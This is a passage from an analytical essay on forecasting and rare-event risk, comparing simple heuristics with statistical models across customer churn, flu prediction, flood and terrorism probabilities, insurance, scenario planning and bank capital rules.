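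The model did better at predicting total purchases by all customers. The yes-or-no test also didn't measure some of the model's predictive ability, because it counted a customer with a 51% chance of returning the same as one with a 99% chance. The managers chose nine months from their experience of the trade, so they had already fitted the rule to the data informally.

A rule based on a fixed gap since the last purchase ignores how often each customer usually buys. If a woman who usually buys clothes every month has bought nothing for eight months, she has probably left, but the rule counts her as active. If a man who buys clothes once a year has bought nothing for ten months, he is behaving normally, but the rule counts him as inactive. In *Timing Customer Reactivation Initiatives*, Holtrop and Wieringa (2020) found that the rule misjudged either frequent or infrequent buyers in two of their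 three data sets.

They also found that more specialized models beat the rule. Their own method tracks the gaps between each customer's purchases and sends a signal when the current gap is unusually long for that customer. In a field test, a firm selling greetings and gifts used these signals to decide when to email customers. These emails brought in 38% more additional revenue than emails sent under the firm's existing policy. This is stronger evidence than a lower error rate because it shows that the firm made better decisions.

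Two other studies favour models. Platzer and Reutterer (2016, *Ticking Away the Moments*) improved the Pareto/NBD model by allowing for customers who buy at regular intervals, as the woman does. *A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts using MCMC, maximum likelihood* reports that models beat heuristics at finding active customers and at predicting how much each person would buy. These results don't settle the question, because Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a study of 60 data sets, covering purchases, hospital admissions and terrorist attacks, in which the hiatus rule beat two common statistical methods, logistic regression and random forests.

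### Last week's flu

Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu. Google's engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries and fitted the model to data from 2003 to 2007. In the first test, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with official figures. It then missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google raised the number of variables to about 160, but the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. After two more updates, Google closed the service in 2015.

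Katsikopoulos and colleagues, who include Gigerenzer, compared the model with a rule that simply copies the latest official figure. If *o*ₜ is the share of visits in week *t*, the rule predicts

*p*ₜ = *o*ₜ₋₁.

The comparison covered every week from March 2007 to August 2015. The average error was 0.20 percentage points for the copying rule and 0.38 for Google's model. A regression that also used only the latest figure, and updated its two parameters every week, did about as well as the rule.

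These results use official figures that the health authorities later corrected. With the figures first published, the average errors were 0.27 for the copying rule, 0.24 for the regression and 0.42 for Google. The rule still beat Google but no longer beat the regression on this measure. The rule also had an advantage in timing. The official figure for the previous week comes out on a Friday, when the current week is nearly over, whereas Google updated its estimates every day. On a Monday, the rule would have had to copy an older figure.

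Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, thinks the rule won because it adapts quickly, and that its simplicity was beside the point. Always predicting the long-run average is just as simple, but it does badly when the average changes. Suppose a figure varies around a fixed average with a variance of 1, and the average then jumps by 5. If nobody updates the old average, the expected squared errors are:

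| Prediction | Before the jump | First week after the jump | Each later week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old average | 1 | 26 | 26 |
| The latest figure | 2 | 27 | 2 |

Copying the latest figure has twice the error in a stable period, because that figure contains random variation. After the jump, copying is wrong once and then recovers. Castle argues that complex models can also adapt if designed to, and cites evidence that searches for terms such as "cough" and "high fever" help to predict flu. David Lazer and co-authors had already found in 2014 that combining Google's estimates with the official figures gave better predictions than using either alone.

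Copying fails badly during exponential growth. If cases double every week, its forecasts are 50% too low. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) responded to their critics with another rule that also accounts for the latest trend. Adding the latest increase to the current number would halve the error when cases double weekly. After 1 and 2 cases, it predicts 3 instead of 4, which is 25% too low.

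### Does stability explain the results?

According to Gigerenzer's *stable-world principle*, complex algorithms do best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. Katsikopoulos and colleagues restate this as an "unstable-world principle" that simple heuristics tend to do well when the future may differ unpredictably from the past. They cite a review by William Sherden in which economists beat simple rules at forecasting stable quantities such as government spending, but lost to them on volatile ones such as interest rates.

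The flu contest fits the principle fairly well. Outbreaks and people's search habits both changed, and a model trained on winter flu missed an epidemic that began in the spring. But a regression refitted every week did just as well as the rule, so how quickly a method adjusts seems to matter more than how many parameters it has.

The principle does not explain why take-the-best predicted better than regression. Czerlinski and her co-authors split each data set at random, so the cases used for testing came from the same population as those used for fitting. Regression predicted less accurately because it was fitted to too few cases.

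DeMiguel and colleagues also simulated 2,000 years of returns from distributions that never changed. Equal shares still beat Markowitz's basic model when the model was fitted to only ten years of data, even with just ten assets. Equal shares can therefore win even in a stable market, though the instability of real markets gives investors another reason to distrust old returns.

Complex methods can also do well in changing conditions. The AI systems in the previous section forecast political and economic events about as well as the best human forecasters. Castle points out that a highly complex method won the M4 competition, in which researchers forecast thousands of time series. That method combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, an old technique that gives more weight to recent figures.

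A better version of the principle would separate scarce data from changing conditions. Methods that estimate little, or that start from strong and roughly correct beliefs, tend to do well when data are scarce, while methods that adjust quickly tend to do well when conditions change. Equal shares suit scarce data but not changing conditions, since the investor's shares stay the same whatever happens. Using the latest flu figure as the forecast suits both, because it needs only one figure and changes with each new one.

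### What an average leaves out

These contests measure average performance over thousands of customers, more than 400 weeks of flu, and many pairs of schools. The researchers also knew the possible answers in advance, and Mousavi and Gigerenzer count this kind of prediction as the mildest form of uncertainty.

In Knight's terms, such cases are close to risk. If the hiatus rule misjudged 17% of a clothing firm's customers, the firm has a statistical probability, based on similar cases, that the rule will misjudge the next customer. The contests are therefore useful to people whose statistics are scarce or soon out of date. They provide much less evidence about decisions that nobody can group with similar ones.

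Even a series of similar decisions may be too short to show how reliable a rule is. The historian Allan Lichtman predicts American presidential elections with a rule that counts factors for and against the party in the White House. Katsikopoulos and colleagues credit it with predicting every election since 1984, including Donald Trump's victory in 2016. In 2024, Lichtman used it to predict that Kamala Harris would win, but she lost. One mistake in about ten elections is still a good record, but so few cases make it hard to tell whether the rule is better than a good poll.

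Shackle's firm has no such series for its new plant, and a low average error could even mislead it. Suppose one method misjudges a project's profit by £1 million every time. Another is right 99 times out of 100 and overestimates the profit by £50 million once. The second method would win a contest of this kind because its average error is half as large, at £0.5 million. But a firm that can't survive a £20 million loss would be safer with the first.

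## Estimating how likely a rare event is

A firm that can't survive a £20 million loss needs to know how likely one is, but its records probably contain no example. Suppose its plant stands beside a river and a serious flood would ruin the firm, but none has reached the site in 50 years. What is the chance of one next year?

### Counting the years without a flood

If every year has the same chance *p* of a flood, and the years are independent, then the chance of 50 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. This is 61% if *p* is 1%, but only about 5% if *p* is 6%. After 50 years without a flood, a statistician would therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is at most about 6%. If *p* were higher, a run this long without a flood would happen less than one time in twenty.

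The *rule of three* gives the 95% upper confidence limit on an event's probability, *p*, as 3/*n* after *n* cases without an event. It works because the chance of seeing no events, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is close to e^(−*np*), which is about 5% when *np* = 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who report no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death may still have a death rate of up to 3%.

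The 6% is an upper limit. To get a probability for next year, the firm also needs a prior, and the choice of prior matters much more than usual when the event has never happened. Statisticians have used several Beta distributions to express ignorance. After 50 years without a flood, Beta(1, 1) gives 1/52, or 1.9%, and Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives 0.5/51, or 1.0%. The probability shrinks towards 0 as the two numbers in the brackets do. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) conclude in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that people should instead build a prior from whatever they know.

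Winkler and colleagues give the example of a contrast agent for medical scans that causes a serious reaction in 15 patients out of 10,000. Doctors try a new agent on 167 patients, and none reacts. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's rate. Winkler and colleagues instead use a prior that averages 0.15%, the old agent's rate, and gives a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%. After updating on the 167 patients, they get a 0.022% probability that the next patient will react. This is more plausible than 1.8%, but it depends heavily on the prior. Even at the old rate, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so their absence is weak evidence that the new agent is safer. A prior with the same average but less spread would have given a probability close to 0.15%.

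Using the upper limit isn't always cautious either, because a doctor who overestimates the rate of false positives will take a real illness less seriously. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the rate of false positives was at the rule of three's limit, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. With the paper's estimate of that rate, it was 5.3%.

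Knight would probably have accepted the years on one river as a class, much as he accepted the buildings in a fire table. Gigerenzer would ask whether the river has changed. If a town upstream has paved over its fields, perhaps only the last 10 years are relevant, which would raise the limit from 6% to 26%. If the firm added the records of 19 similar rivers and found no floods in the combined 1,000 years, the limit would fall to 0.3%. But one storm can flood several rivers, and some of them may have dams, so the firm would still face Knight's problem of deciding which cases are alike.

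Shackle would point out that something other than a flood could ruin the plant. A probabilist can answer this well by counting ruin from any cause. If 300 similar plants have each run for a year without being ruined, the limit is 1% for all causes together, including those nobody has thought of. The method works only for causes that were already present in those years, and it doesn't help with a new kind of plant.

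### Beyond the largest event on record

The river has had smaller floods, and *extreme value theory* uses them to estimate the chance of larger ones. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain that most well-known distributions look alike far enough out. Above a high threshold *u*,

P(X > *x* given X > *u*) ≈ (1 + γ(*x* − *u*)/σ)^(−1/γ).

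Here σ sets the scale, and γ determines how quickly large values become rare. If γ is negative, there is a largest possible value. If γ is 0, the probability falls exponentially with size. If γ is positive, the probability eventually falls as a power of the size, as it does for the Pareto distribution in Taleb's argument, with exponent α = 1/γ.

Suppose the firm has a 1 in 10 chance each year of losing more than £1 million, and losses above that follow a pure power law. The chance of losing more than £100 million is then smaller by a factor of 100^α, which makes it 1 in 10,000 if α is 1.5 and 1 in 100,000 if α is 2.

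The firm can't tell from a short record which exponent is right. With *k* losses above the threshold, the standard error of the estimate is about α/√*k*. If the firm has 20 such losses and estimates α at 1.5, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.2, and the factor anywhere from about 50 to 20,000. Lowering the threshold would reduce the standard error by including more losses, but it could bias the estimate, because small losses may follow a different pattern. Gigerenzer uses the same trade-off between bias and variance to defend simple rules.

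The choice of formula can matter even more. In December 1999, more than 410 mm of rain fell in one day at an airport in Venezuela, almost three times the previous record. *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003) puts the death toll at about 30,000. Engineers had traditionally used the *Gumbel model*, which fixes γ at 0. When fitted to the yearly maximums before 1999, it implied that such a day would come once in 17 million years, according to *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005). Coles and Pericchi let the data determine γ, used daily readings, and allowed for seasons and for errors in the estimates. Their model, also fitted to pre-1999 data, gave about a 1 in 3 chance of such a day within 50 years.

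Sisson and colleagues did a similar comparison for Lake Managua in Nicaragua, which Hurricane Mitch flooded in 1998. These are the average waits for a flood of that size when they left Mitch out of the data:

| Model | Single best estimate | Allowing for errors in the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, with γ fixed at 0 | 823,570 years | 343,042 years |
| γ estimated from the data | 916 years | 311 years |

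The better analyses were done after the disasters, with the benefit of knowing which estimates had failed. Even so, Sisson and colleagues point out that the lake's record without Mitch was enough to reject the Gumbel model at the usual levels of significance. It left γ uncertain, with an estimate of 0.21 and a standard error of 0.11. Short records can give very unstable estimates when γ is free to vary. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling*, tested this with a climate simulation that provided 660 years of data for comparison. Estimates of rare heat from a 36-year sample varied hugely depending on which years were in it. *Extremes of solar spectral irradiance in the SORCE/XPS record* (2026) treats its estimates for periods beyond its 15 years of data as model-based scenarios.

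### Could anyone have given a probability to 9/11?

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, had far more data, on 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They removed the attack on New York of September 11, 2001, and asked how likely the remaining attacks made at least one of that size over the 40 years:

| Shape of the tail | Probability |
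|---|---|
| Power law, for attacks with at least 10 deaths | 30% |
| Power law, with the threshold estimated too | 35% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% |
| Log-normal | 11% |

The last two curves eventually fall faster than any power law. Statistical tests could not distinguish between the three shapes, even with this much data.

The study is still a strong reply to Shackle. An analyst in 1998 might never have listed an attack with hijacked airliners, but the method didn't require anyone to list possible attacks. Clauset and Woodard got similar results from data that stopped in 1998. In their 2014 rejoinder to critics, they argue that the frequency of much smaller attacks may give accurate probabilities for large ones. So a probability can cover an event that nobody has imagined, as long as the event can be measured on the same scale as past events.

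Knight's objection is harder to answer, because the result depends on how one groups the attacks. When Clauset and Woodard analysed international attacks separately, they put the chance of at least one that large at 48%. The table's figures are all lower, even though they cover international attacks too, so the two sets of estimates can't both be right. When Clauset and Woodard divided all the attacks by type of weapon, the overall figure rose to 56%.

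The forecasts for 2012–2021 depended heavily on how many deadly attacks there would be each year. The number had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan. With 400 attacks a year, the three tail shapes gave a 4–12% chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11. With 2,000 a year they gave 19–46%, and with 10,000 a year 64–94%. The number of future attacks mattered more than the shape of the tail, and extreme value theory cannot predict that number. A probabilist can assign probabilities to the three scenarios and average the results, but those probabilities would be judgments about politics.

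### Allowing for a mistaken model

So far, the probabilities have all assumed that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that for very small probabilities, a mistake in the argument may be far more likely than the disaster itself. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

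Suppose a model gives a disaster a chance of 1 in a million. There is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and if it is, the true chance is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility of a mistake, so making the model's own figure more precise would hardly help.

A 1% chance of a mistake isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though these were mostly slips in rounding and copying. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, American physicists expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded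 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

The other number that the formula needs, the chance of disaster if the model is wrong, is much harder to find:

| Chance of disaster if the model is wrong | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1,001 in a million |

This is a form of Shackle's residual hypothesis, because it covers every way the model could be wrong, including ways nobody has thought of. Knight could ask which class of arguments the 1% comes from, because a safety report on a particle accelerator is not much like a typical medical paper. Ord and colleagues agree that error rates may differ between fields. Gigerenzer's worry about stability matters less for a particle accelerator, because the laws of physics don't change, but it applies fully to a model of a bank or an epidemic.

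Ord and colleagues answer that even crude guesses are better than assuming that the argument can't be wrong. Some object that a mistake in the argument could just as well make the disaster less likely, but they point out that almost any alternative to a tiny probability is higher. It need not be much higher, though. A safety analysis for an American accelerator put the yearly chance of a particular disaster that would destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion, relying partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived similar natural collisions. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting this serious flaw, they put the yearly chance below 1 in a trillion, so the correction did not make the accelerator look more dangerous.

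The best protection against a mistaken argument is a second argument that doesn't depend on it. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. The gain is smaller if both rely on the same theory or data.

### Telling 1% from 0.1%

Suppose one forecaster gives the flood a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.1%. If the flood would cost the firm £20 million, the expected loss is £200,000 a year on the first forecast and £20,000 on the second. A flood wall that costs £100,000 a year is therefore worth building only if the first forecaster is right.

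If there is no flood next year, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.000001. Both are excellent, and the second forecaster has the better score even if the first was right. The firm needs many comparable cases to tell them apart:

| Number of cases | Chance of no floods if 1% is right | Chance of no floods if 0.1% is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
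| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

If the firm sees no floods in 300 cases, it can reject a probability of 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, by the rule of three. But the Brier score can favor the less accurate forecaster. If the true probability is 1%, there is about a 20% chance of seeing at most one flood in 300 cases, and the forecaster who said 0.1% would then score better than the one who said 1%.

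One flood would be fairly strong evidence for the first forecast, because a flood is ten times as probable on that forecast as on the second. But the firm would wait 100 years for a flood on average if the first forecaster is right, and 1,000 years if the second is. Most rivers and all forecasters change in that time.

A probabilist would ask both forecasters about 30 rivers for 10 years and score each forecaster's 300 forecasts. This works if the floods are independent and skill at judging one river carries over to the others. Knight would point out that skill with rivers may not carry over to a new technology, and Shackle would add that the test scores forecasters only on dangers that someone has listed. Ord and colleagues suggest testing whether a model also predicts smaller, more common disasters correctly. The firm would learn much sooner whether the forecasters were right about minor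 floods, but would have to extrapolate from those to ruinous ones.

### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Many engineers organise these estimates using a definition from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They define risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario *s*ᵢ has a probability *p*ᵢ and a consequence *x*ᵢ, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

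R = {⟨*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ⟩}.

This differs from Knight's use of the word, because the probabilities may be judgments. The plant might have these scenarios, treated as mutually exclusive:

| Scenario | Yearly probability | Loss | Chance of losing at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery fire | 0.020 | £1 million | 0.031 |
| Flood | 0.010 | £20 million | 0.011 |
| Explosion | 0.001 | £50 million | 0.001 |

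The last column is the running total of the probabilities from the bottom up, and plotting it against the losses gives a *risk curve*. Kaplan and Garrick prefer this to an expected loss, which is the same for a 1% chance of losing £20 million as for a certain loss of £200,000. To show how unsure they are of the probabilities, they draw a family of curves. For example, they might be 90% confident that the true curve lies below the highest one.

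Kaplan and Garrick reject the complaint that people can't use probability without enough data. When data are scarce, they write, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". This follows from their definition of probability as a measure of a person's knowledge, but it doesn't mean the resulting number is a good guide to action.

Kaplan and Garrick use Bayes's rule to estimate the probability of their catch-all "other" category. Their evidence is that no "other" scenario has ever happened, since they would have added any that had to the list. The count is therefore always zero, however often surprises occur. If five unforeseen accidents happen in 1,000 plant-years, the analysts add five scenarios to the list and still record no "other" accidents. They should instead compare each accident with the list as it stood at the time, as the firm did with its 40 past projects. This would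 give a rate of about 1 in 200 plant-years.

Kaplan and Garrick also argue that an incomplete list is no reason to reject nuclear reactors, because the list for any alternative is incomplete too. This is a fair reply to someone who demands a complete list, but the list for a familiar technology may omit fewer scenarios than the list for a new one. Garrick later called incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. The definition is still in use, and TU Delft's university textbook *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* teaches the triplets with an added "other" scenario.

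Derbyshire adds that a risk analysis can change the risk it describes. When a central bank finds a danger and regulates it, financial firms look for ways around the rules, and the danger may reappear elsewhere. Analysts can include these responses as new scenarios, but they then have to predict how people will react to a rule that does not yet exist.

Kutej and Rass (2026) reviewed current practice in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, starting from about 370 candidate publications. They found that probabilistic methods are still the most common, partly because regulators in fields such as nuclear energy want numbers. The alternatives are fuzzy logic and related theories, structured expert judgment, diagrams, and combinations of methods. The first group includes possibility theory, which is related to Shackle's potential surprise. Kutej and Rass note that these methods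 can express vague knowledge but lack common standards for calibration. They leave sets of probabilities out of their main classification because they consider them only partly suited to routine risk management.

Kutej and Rass advise analysts to choose a method according to the kind of uncertainty, the data and the decision, though nobody has yet tested whether their guide leads to better choices. In their example, a hospital wants to know how likely it is to lose power. Its engineers can use records to estimate how often components fail, but they may not know how a fault would spread through the backup generators, switches and fuel supply. Kutej and Rass also recognise *ignorance*, in which people don't know the relevant outcomes or mechanisms and can't give even a meaningful range of probabilities.

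## Preparing for rare events

A hospital that can't say how likely it is to lose power can still buy a second generator, but it has to decide how much to spend and what to go without to pay for it. Knight, Shackle and Gigerenzer would each approach this decision differently, but a defender of expected loss would say that all three end up needing a probability.

### When losses come together

Knight's first remedy is to pool losses, but flood losses are hard to pool. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses beside one river. Each has a 1% chance of flooding in a given year, and a flood would cost its owner £100,000. If the houses flooded independently, about 100 would flood each year, and annual premiums of £1,000 per house would cover the claims. If they all flood together, the insurer may collect £10 million a year for decades without a claim, then owe £1 billion in a single week. That is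 a century of premiums, and the flood may come in the first year. Covering more houses beside the same river would only increase the amount owed.

Pooling also fails when the cases are too different from one another for anyone to work out a rate, since a bigger pool does not cancel an error in the rate. Feduzi and colleagues reproduce a checklist from the reinsurer Swiss Re, under which an insurable loss should be measurable, independent of other losses, bearable at its worst, moderate on average and fairly frequent, with little moral hazard or adverse selection. Car accidents meet these conditions well. A great flood fails several of them, and a terrorist attack also fails the condition that the loss be measurable.

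Insurers still cover some such losses by limiting how much they can lose. The flood insurer might cover at most 2,000 houses beside the river, so that its worst loss is £200 million. It could then pay a *reinsurer*, a company that insures insurers, to cover any part of the loss above £50 million. The reinsurer may also cover earthquakes in Japan and hurricanes in Florida, which are unlikely to happen in the same year as the flood.

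To set its limit, the insurer has to know what it would lose in a flood, which is much easier to estimate than the chance of one. The reinsurer needs some idea of the probability to set a price, but a rough upper bound may be enough. Feduzi and colleagues report Keynes's point that a Lloyd's underwriter who names a premium shows only that he thinks the probability is below some number. They also quote two veterans of the Lloyd's market, who say that under high uncertainty they decide by qualitative methods and use probabilities only "as an illustration".

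Some losses are too large or too poorly understood for even reinsurers to cover, and the government may then cover part of them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, reinsurers largely stopped covering terrorism in the United States, and in 2002 Congress created a federal programme to share the losses. Under the 2019 renewal, the programme applies once an attack causes more than $200 million of insured losses. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $1.2 billion of claims would pay its $200 million deductible and 20% of the remaining $1 billion, or $400 million in all. The government would pay $800 million. Neither insurers nor the government have to pay for losses above $100 billion in a year, so policyholders bear those.

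The government can recover some of its money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies. This is Knight's method of spreading a loss among many people, except that most of them pay after the event, when nobody needs to know how likely it was. The drawback is moral hazard. If a state pays for every flood, builders will put more houses beside rivers.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) want to adapt an exercise from this programme to disasters caused by advanced AI. They take Knightian uncertainty to mean that analysts can list the possible events but not give their probabilities, and argue that uncertainty about AI is deeper because nobody can list the events either. The American programme already asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues propose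 that one team write equally detailed stories about AI, such as one in which a terrorist uses a model to make a nerve agent, and that a separate group of underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. This separation is useful because an underwriter who didn't write a vivid story can more easily judge it improbable. But the underwriters have no past AI disasters to check their estimates against, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, so more rounds may lengthen the list of events without improving the probabilities. They also warn governments not to adopt the strictest possible rules solely because someone has imagined a scenario in which the world ends.

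### Planning for what one can't dismiss

A director who follows Shackle plans around her focus loss or, more cautiously, around the worst loss she can't rule out. If a flood would ruin the firm, she might raise the machines above the flood level, build a smaller plant or keep more cash. Someone who follows maxmin may do the same, but would first need a range of probabilities.

Many firms and governments do something similar in *scenario planning*, in which they write several stories about the future and check how a plan would fare in each. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* traces the method to a problem at the American Department of Defense after the Second World War. New weapons took years to develop, and the Soviet Union would respond with weapons of its own, so officials had to choose between designs without knowing what they would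 face.

In a common modern version, the planners choose two very important factors that are hard to foresee. They pick two opposite values for each factor, both extreme but believable, and write a story for each of the four combinations. For the new plant, the factors might be demand and the price of energy. A plan that makes money with strong demand and cheap energy might ruin the firm if demand is weak and energy is expensive. The directors would then look for changes that help in the bad stories without costing too much in the good ones.

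The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous. Its forecasts were of little use when trends changed suddenly, so its planners wrote scenarios without probabilities, including one that described an oil crisis. When the crises of the 1970s came, Shell was able to cut its capacity while its rivals were left with too much. Shackle later wrote to Michael Jefferson, then Shell's chief economist, of the "essential unity" between his ideas and Shell's scenarios.

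One success is weak evidence for a method, particularly since people have less reason to write about firms whose scenarios missed what happened. Derbyshire himself says the field has as many as 23 techniques and needs more research into which ones work. His 2025 trial of question wording supports one part of the method. People asked for values that were "extreme, yet still probable" gave less extreme answers than people asked for surprising ones, so planners who want extreme answers should probably leave out the word "probable".

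### Adding surprise to risk analysis

In his 2026 paper, Derbyshire proposes that risk analysts use potential surprise alongside their existing tools. They would compare options by their focus gains and focus losses, much as Shackle's director compares plants. They could also rate how surprising "anything else" would be, and revise that rating as the world changes without adjusting their other figures.

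Derbyshire also wants analysts to consider how others will respond to a decision. Writing in early 2026, he suggests that the United States and Israel intervened in Iran without considering that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz. This is an odd example of an unknown danger, because strategists had discussed such a closure for decades. If the planners neglected it, they needed to take a familiar scenario more seriously, and a better way to imagine new ones would not have helped.

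Losses are also hard to compare when they come in different units. In an epidemic, one option may fill the intensive care wards while another shrinks the economy by 20%. Derbyshire suggests ranking the objectives by priority and checking the options against each in turn, until one is found whose extreme outcomes are acceptable on every objective. This works if such an option exists. If every option is unacceptable on some objective, as ministers may well have felt in March 2020, they still have to decide how much economic damage to accept to save a given number of lives.

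### Did models delay Britain's quarantine?

Derbyshire blames expected-value thinking for Britain's two-week delay in early 2020, although averaging over the possible growth rates would have favoured acting quickly, as we saw earlier. His own argument for speed also relies on exponential growth. He cites an estimate that acting one week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives, and uses the virus's exponential spread to infer that the whole delay may have led to "many more than 50,000" deaths.

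Exponential growth implies the opposite. Suppose D people died, and each week of delay multiplied the number of deaths by *k*. Then

lives saved by acting one week earlier = D − D/*k* = 23,000

lives saved by acting a further week earlier = D/*k* − D/*k*² = 23,000/*k*.

The second saving is smaller, because there were fewer infections to prevent in the earlier week. The two savings total 23,000 × (1 + 1/*k*), which is below 46,000 for any *k* above 1. If each week of delay doubled the deaths (*k* = 2), the two weeks caused 34,500 deaths. That is still a terrible toll, but one can only work it out with a model.

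Modellers as a group did not recommend waiting either. In mid-March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything, and about 250,000 under milder measures. The government told people to stay at home a week later. The objection to Derbyshire's reading is therefore strong.

Derbyshire argues more convincingly that waiting was irreversible. While officials collected data, they lost the chance to contain the outbreak with little harm. An expected-value calculation can account for the value of keeping such an option open, but only if somebody thinks to include it. A minister who considered the worst outcome he couldn't rule out would have seen a reason to hurry without knowing the growth rate.

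A minister following Derbyshire's procedure could also have decided to wait, if he found an economic collapse more arresting than full hospitals. A strict quarantine had frightening possible losses too, and Derbyshire grants that worries about the economy may have been behind the delay.

### Simple rules for bank capital

For rare disasters, Gigerenzer recommends simple rules that don't depend on estimating a disaster's probability, and he has worked on such rules for banks. A bank's *capital* is the funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses first. A bank with £100 of assets and £5 of capital can lose up to £5 and still repay everyone it owes.

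The *leverage ratio* is capital divided by total assets, whatever those assets are. Regulators have mostly relied on a different ratio, in which safer assets count for less. Under the first international rules, agreed in Basel in 1988, a loan to a business counted in full and a mortgage counted for half. A bank's capital had to be at least 8% of the weighted total. Here are two banks with the same leverage:

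| | Only business loans | Only mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | £100 | £100 |
| Capital | £5 | £5 |
| Leverage ratio | 5% | 5% |
| Risk-weighted assets | £100 | £50 |
| Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | 5% | 10% |

Only the second bank passes. From 2004, new rules let banks estimate the risks of their loans with their own models. A large bank that once needed fewer than ten calculations to work out its required capital might now need hundreds of thousands, or millions.

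*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic, Gigerenzer and colleagues, 2021), which began as work for the Bank of England, tested how well various indicators predicted which large banks in several countries would fail in the global financial crisis. Simple indicators, such as the leverage ratio and the ratio of loans to deposits, often did better than more complex measures. A fast-and-frugal tree that combined a few indicators did about as well as a regression that used more information.

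This evidence is useful, but it comes from one crisis. Many of the banks failed for related reasons, so the sample contains far fewer independent tests than banks. The crisis also particularly favoured the leverage ratio, which ignores judgments about how risky assets are, because banks had lost heavily on mortgage securities that the rules treated as safe. The ratio might do worse in a crisis that mainly hit banks with loans already recognised as risky.

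Aikman and colleagues also simulated how much capital different rules would require. They used records of bond defaults from 1920 to 2011 to create 100 artificial histories, each 100,000 years long, and counted how often a bank's losses on business loans exceeded the capital it had to hold. For the portfolio as a whole, this never happened under the 1988 rule. Under the model-based rule, which was meant to fail once in 1,000 years, it happened once every 100 years on average.

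However, the model-based rule required only two-thirds as much capital as the simple rule. A bank with more capital will naturally run out less often, so the result doesn't show that simplicity made the difference. A better reason to distrust the model is that, in the simulation, it estimated the risk of default from the previous five years. After a long calm, the estimate fell, so the bank held less capital when the next wave of defaults came. In an illustrative century of loans to weaker companies, capital fell short five times when the model used five years of data and once when it used twenty. Relying on the latest figure worked well for flu, which changes gradually from week to week, but it is dangerous when trouble arrives suddenly after years of quiet.

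### Targeting risk or ignoring it

The leverage ratio ignores risk. A bank needs the same capital for £100 of government bonds as for £100 of risky loans, so if the loans pay more interest, it may sell the bonds and make the loans. Smith (2020), in *The leverage ratio*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, calls this the main criticism but reports that the requirement does not seem to have caused excessive risk-taking.

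Regulators can also use both ratios. In a 2012 speech, summarised in the Bank of England's *The dog and the frisbee*, the Bank's Andrew Haldane proposed giving the leverage ratio the same status as the risk-weighted one. A bank that buys riskier assets needs more capital under the risk-weighted rule. If the risk weights are wrong, the leverage rule still limits how much the bank can borrow. Aikman and colleagues also recommend using simple rules alongside complex ones, a more modest claim than Gigerenzer sometimes makes for simple rules.

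He is harsher about *value-at-risk*, the measure behind the model-based rules. It is the loss that a bank should exceed only with some small probability, such as 1 in 1,000 a year. Neth and Gigerenzer write that large banks' value-at-risk calculations "missed every crisis and prevented none". One bank that suffers a once-in-1,000-years loss might just be unlucky, but if dozens do in the same few years, something is wrong with their models.

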